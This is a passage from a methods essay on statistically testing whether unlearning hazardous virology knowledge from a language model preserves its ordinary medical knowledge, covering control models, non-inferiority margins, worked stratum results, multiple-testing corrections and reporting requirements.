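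Before drawing any questions, the developer randomly splits the topics in each stratum into two halves. The developer can use the first half for the retain set and for choosing training settings. Test questions come only from the second half, so the developer can't train on the topics being tested. Because training may have protected topics in the first half, the result may slightly overstate the loss over the whole domain, which is better than understating it in a safety check.

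A program then draws 250 topics from the second half of each stratum, and a writer produces one question on each. Two experts label the questions before anyone sees the altered model's answers. If a question's answer must change, the developer replaces the question with a new random draw. The developer also replaces disputed questions but keeps them for a separate report.

### The control model

Further training can make a model slightly worse at everything, whatever the training is meant to remove. To separate this general decline from damage specific to subjects near virology, the developer makes a *control model* by training another copy of the original to forget an unrelated subject, perhaps the history of motor racing. The method, settings, number of steps, retain set and size of the forget set stay the same.

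Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give an example of general damage that could be mistaken for local damage. They taught a model facts about invented people, then used gradient ascent to remove some of the facts about 20 of them. The average probability of correct answers about those people's other facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624. For people who were not targets, it fell almost as far, from 0.995 to 0.658. Without that comparison, the first drop could look like forgetting that had spread from the removed facts to others about the same people.

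The control's forget set should contain things the original model knows. When Kim and colleagues added an equal number of facts the model had never learned, the probability for the untargeted people fell to 0.412. Using an invented sport as the control would therefore probably exaggerate the general damage and make the damage around virology look less specific than it is.

A control can also fail because its training damages the model too much. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) used a control that ran the same edits with the answers shuffled among the facts. After 100 edits, the control showed that one apparent side effect came from the training procedure itself. After 1,000, the shuffled edits had destroyed the model, so it was no longer a useful comparison. The developer should check that the control has forgotten motor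 racing and can still answer ordinary questions.

The control helps explain a loss, but the release decision should depend on the full loss, because a wrong answer about measles is just as bad for a patient when general degradation caused it.

### Setting the margin

A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss that the developer and the model's users have agreed to accept. Drug regulators use such margins to decide whether a new treatment is unacceptably worse than an existing one. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the test. The test assumes that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, M, and rejects that assumption only if the upper confidence limit for the difference (in a preservation test, the loss) is below M.

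This puts the burden of proof on the developer. In an ordinary significance test, a developer who asks too few questions will probably find no significant loss. Here, too few questions produce a high upper limit, and the model fails.

A model can pass a check and still be measurably worse. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found that 12 models performed equally well in the two languages to within a margin of 10 points, but four of them still had a detectable difference of up to 4.8 points.

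The people who will rely on the answers should set the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases the margin on how much loss is clinically acceptable and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. For the nearest stratum, a hospital's infection-control staff could judge a loss by how many more wrong answers they would get each day. If they ask 200 questions a day about viral disease, a loss of 5 percentage points means 10 more wrong answers a day.

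They might accept only 2, which would be a margin of 1 point. If 40 percent of answers change, confirming that the loss is within that margin would take nearly 25,000 questions, even for a model with no average loss. For trials in this position, the EMA advises admitting that the evidence can't meet the standard rather than choosing a looser margin because it is achievable. The EMA also doesn't let a company widen the margin in advance because of benefits the company hopes to show elsewhere. A developer may believe that removing hazardous virology justifies some loss in medicine, but should argue for that after measuring both.

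The example uses a margin of 5 points for every stratum to keep the arithmetic simple. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) rightly prefers a margin tied to a practical criterion over a round number like this one. The developer should record the margin before seeing results, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) did with its margin of 2 points.

Poor questions make the test easier to pass because they can miss damage, leaving the two models looking alike. EMA calls the ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity* and regards it as critical in these trials. The developer can check for it by continuing the virology removal well past the point where ordinary medical answers start to deteriorate, then giving the test to that damaged version. If the damaged version also passes, the original pass is little evidence that the removal left ordinary medical answers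 intact.

### Results

Each model answers every question twice, and the loss on a question is the difference between the two models' average scores. The upper limit for a stratum is

loss + 1.645 × √(share of answers that change / 250)

with everything expressed as a proportion. For the nearest stratum, this is 0.09 + 1.645 × 0.04, or 15.6 points. Using the changed share as the variance makes the limit slightly too high.

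| Stratum | Weight | Answers that change (%) | Loss (points) | Upper limit (points) | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.05 | 40 | 9.0 | 15.6 | No |
| Near | 0.15 | 20 | 4.0 | 8.7 | No |
| Far | 0.30 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Farthest | 0.50 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Whole domain | 1.00 | 10 | 1.45 | 3.1 | Yes |

The whole domain passes comfortably, but the two strata closest to the target fail. The nearest stratum has so little weight that even a 40-point loss there would have left the limit for the whole domain at 4.6 points. A developer could release this model if they had promised only a small average loss, but not if they had promised that it was still reliable on viral disease.

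The model has almost certainly become worse in the nearest stratum, though the loss could be as small as 2 or 3 points. The near stratum also failed, but its result is compatible with no loss.

The design is part of the problem, because 250 questions are too few for a 5-point margin when many answers change. If the nearest stratum had no average loss but 40 percent of its answers changed, equally often for better and for worse, it would pass only about 35 percent of the time. To give each stratum an 80 percent chance of passing when it has no average loss, the developer would need about 990 questions in the nearest stratum, then about 495, 250 and 100 in the strata progressively farther away.

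Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends fixing a stopping rule in advance. Here the rule could be that a failed stratum gets one more draw, of a size set beforehand, and that the developer reports both draws. This would guard against the temptation to keep adding questions until the stratum passes.

Now suppose the control model lost 1 point in every stratum. The model with virology removed then lost about 8 points more than the control in the nearest stratum, 3 more in the near one, and no more in the far one. The developer should start by repairing the model's knowledge of viral disease, perhaps with more retain questions from the first half of the topics. The 8-point difference is uncertain, with a standard error of around 4 points if the two altered models disagree on 40 percent of the questions.

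### Testing four strata at once

Whether four tests require a correction depends on how the developer will use the results. If the developer will release the model only when every stratum passes, each test can stay at the 5 percent level, because a model with an unacceptable loss in one stratum will wrongly pass that stratum's test at most 5 percent of the time. But a sound model is more likely to be rejected than it would be with a single test, since it can fail any of the four.

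If the developer wants to advertise whichever strata pass, it needs to correct for multiple tests, because each test is another chance of a false claim. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of claims, which gives 1.25 percent each and replaces 1.645 in the formula with 2.24. The limit for the far stratum then rises from 4.3 to 5.5 points, so that stratum fails, and the developer can make the claim only for the farthest stratum.

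*PRISM* (2026) applied this correction to five claims that two methods were equivalent, testing each at 1 percent. All five differences fell within its 7-point margin, but the paper describes the finding as exploratory because the margin was set after the main results were known.

### What to report

Singh proposes five lines for any claim that a compressed model matches its original: the margin, the paired test at that margin, the answers that changed, the sample size against the size required, and the result for each question. A preservation test needs a few more details:

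- the domain statement, and everything left out of it
- the sources of the topics, the number in each stratum and the reason for the weights
- the margin for each stratum, who set it and when
- for each stratum, the number of questions, the answers lost and gained, the loss and its upper limit
- the disputed questions and how many of them the model lost
- the control model's losses and its forget set
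- how the developer kept test topics out of the retain set
- model versions, dates, prompts, settings and the exact scoring rule

The scoring rule can change a test result more than removing the capability does. Singh raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2 to 56.6 percent by changing only how a program extracted the answers from the same text.

Publishing the result for each question conflicts with keeping the test secret. The developer could publish questions after retiring them and let an outside auditor see the current ones.

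### Three objections

The plan is expensive. If writing and checking a question takes five minutes and each of the two experts takes one minute to label it, 1,000 questions take about 117 hours of people's time. Training the control model also doubles the training cost. Developers can reuse the list of topics for later removals, which saves some work. Stricter margins require more questions. For compressed models on MMLU, Singh calculates that a 3-point margin typically requires 962 questions, a 2-point margin 2,164 and a 1-point margin 8,656. A developer who can't afford enough questions for a strict margin should make a weaker claim.

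If language models help write the frame and questions, they may share blind spots with the model under test, and they may refuse to write about the topics closest to the target. *RippleBench* dropped topics because of such refusals, though only two in its biology set. In this plan the topics come from documents and users, so a model mainly supplies wording, and a person can write any question it refuses. The developer can also ask a few nurses and virologists to write 50 questions without seeing the list of topics, then count how many fall outside it. This would catch omissions that people notice, though people trained in the same hospitals may share blind spots too.

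The hardest objection to answer is that developers will tune their models to a published plan. New random questions prevent them from memorizing answers, and a developer who protects knowledge across thousands of medical topics has achieved much of what the test is for. But abilities outside the plan could still suffer. Anand chose the settings of one editing method only by whether the edits worked and left nearby facts unchanged. After 1,000 edits, the model's MMLU score was the same as before, but its accuracy at answering questions from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents had fallen from 59.2 to 47.1 percent.

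A hospital whose model reads documents should therefore include that task in the domain. To look for failures in abilities that nobody thought to include, the developer can reserve part of the budget for a separate search that covers different tasks each time.

### With only 200 questions

A team that can ask only 200 questions should first drop the far and farthest strata, along with any claim about the whole domain. With 50 questions in each of the four strata, the upper limit on the loss in the nearest stratum would be almost 15 points above the measured loss. An existing exam, with the answer options removed so that the model has to write its answers, can serve as a rough check for widespread damage, though it would probably miss a loss of a point or two.

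The team could then draw 130 questions at random from the nearest stratum and 50 from the near one, without setting quotas for form or wording. The other 20 would be questions that the hospital's infection-control staff consider essential, because a small random sample could miss them. The team should report the results for these 20 individually and leave them out of the average.

With the same shares of changed answers, this test would reliably detect losses of about 16 points in the nearest stratum and 18 in the near one. It could not confirm that the loss in the nearest stratum is under 5 points, because even a measured loss of zero would have an upper limit of 9 points. The team can report that it found no large loss in the model's knowledge of viral disease, but not that this knowledge is undiminished.

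The control model can wait until the test finds a loss that needs explaining. The team should still ask 30 of the 130 questions again after each of the two passages. This requires no new questions, and the damage Ling and colleagues found after sensitive text was large enough for a small test to detect.
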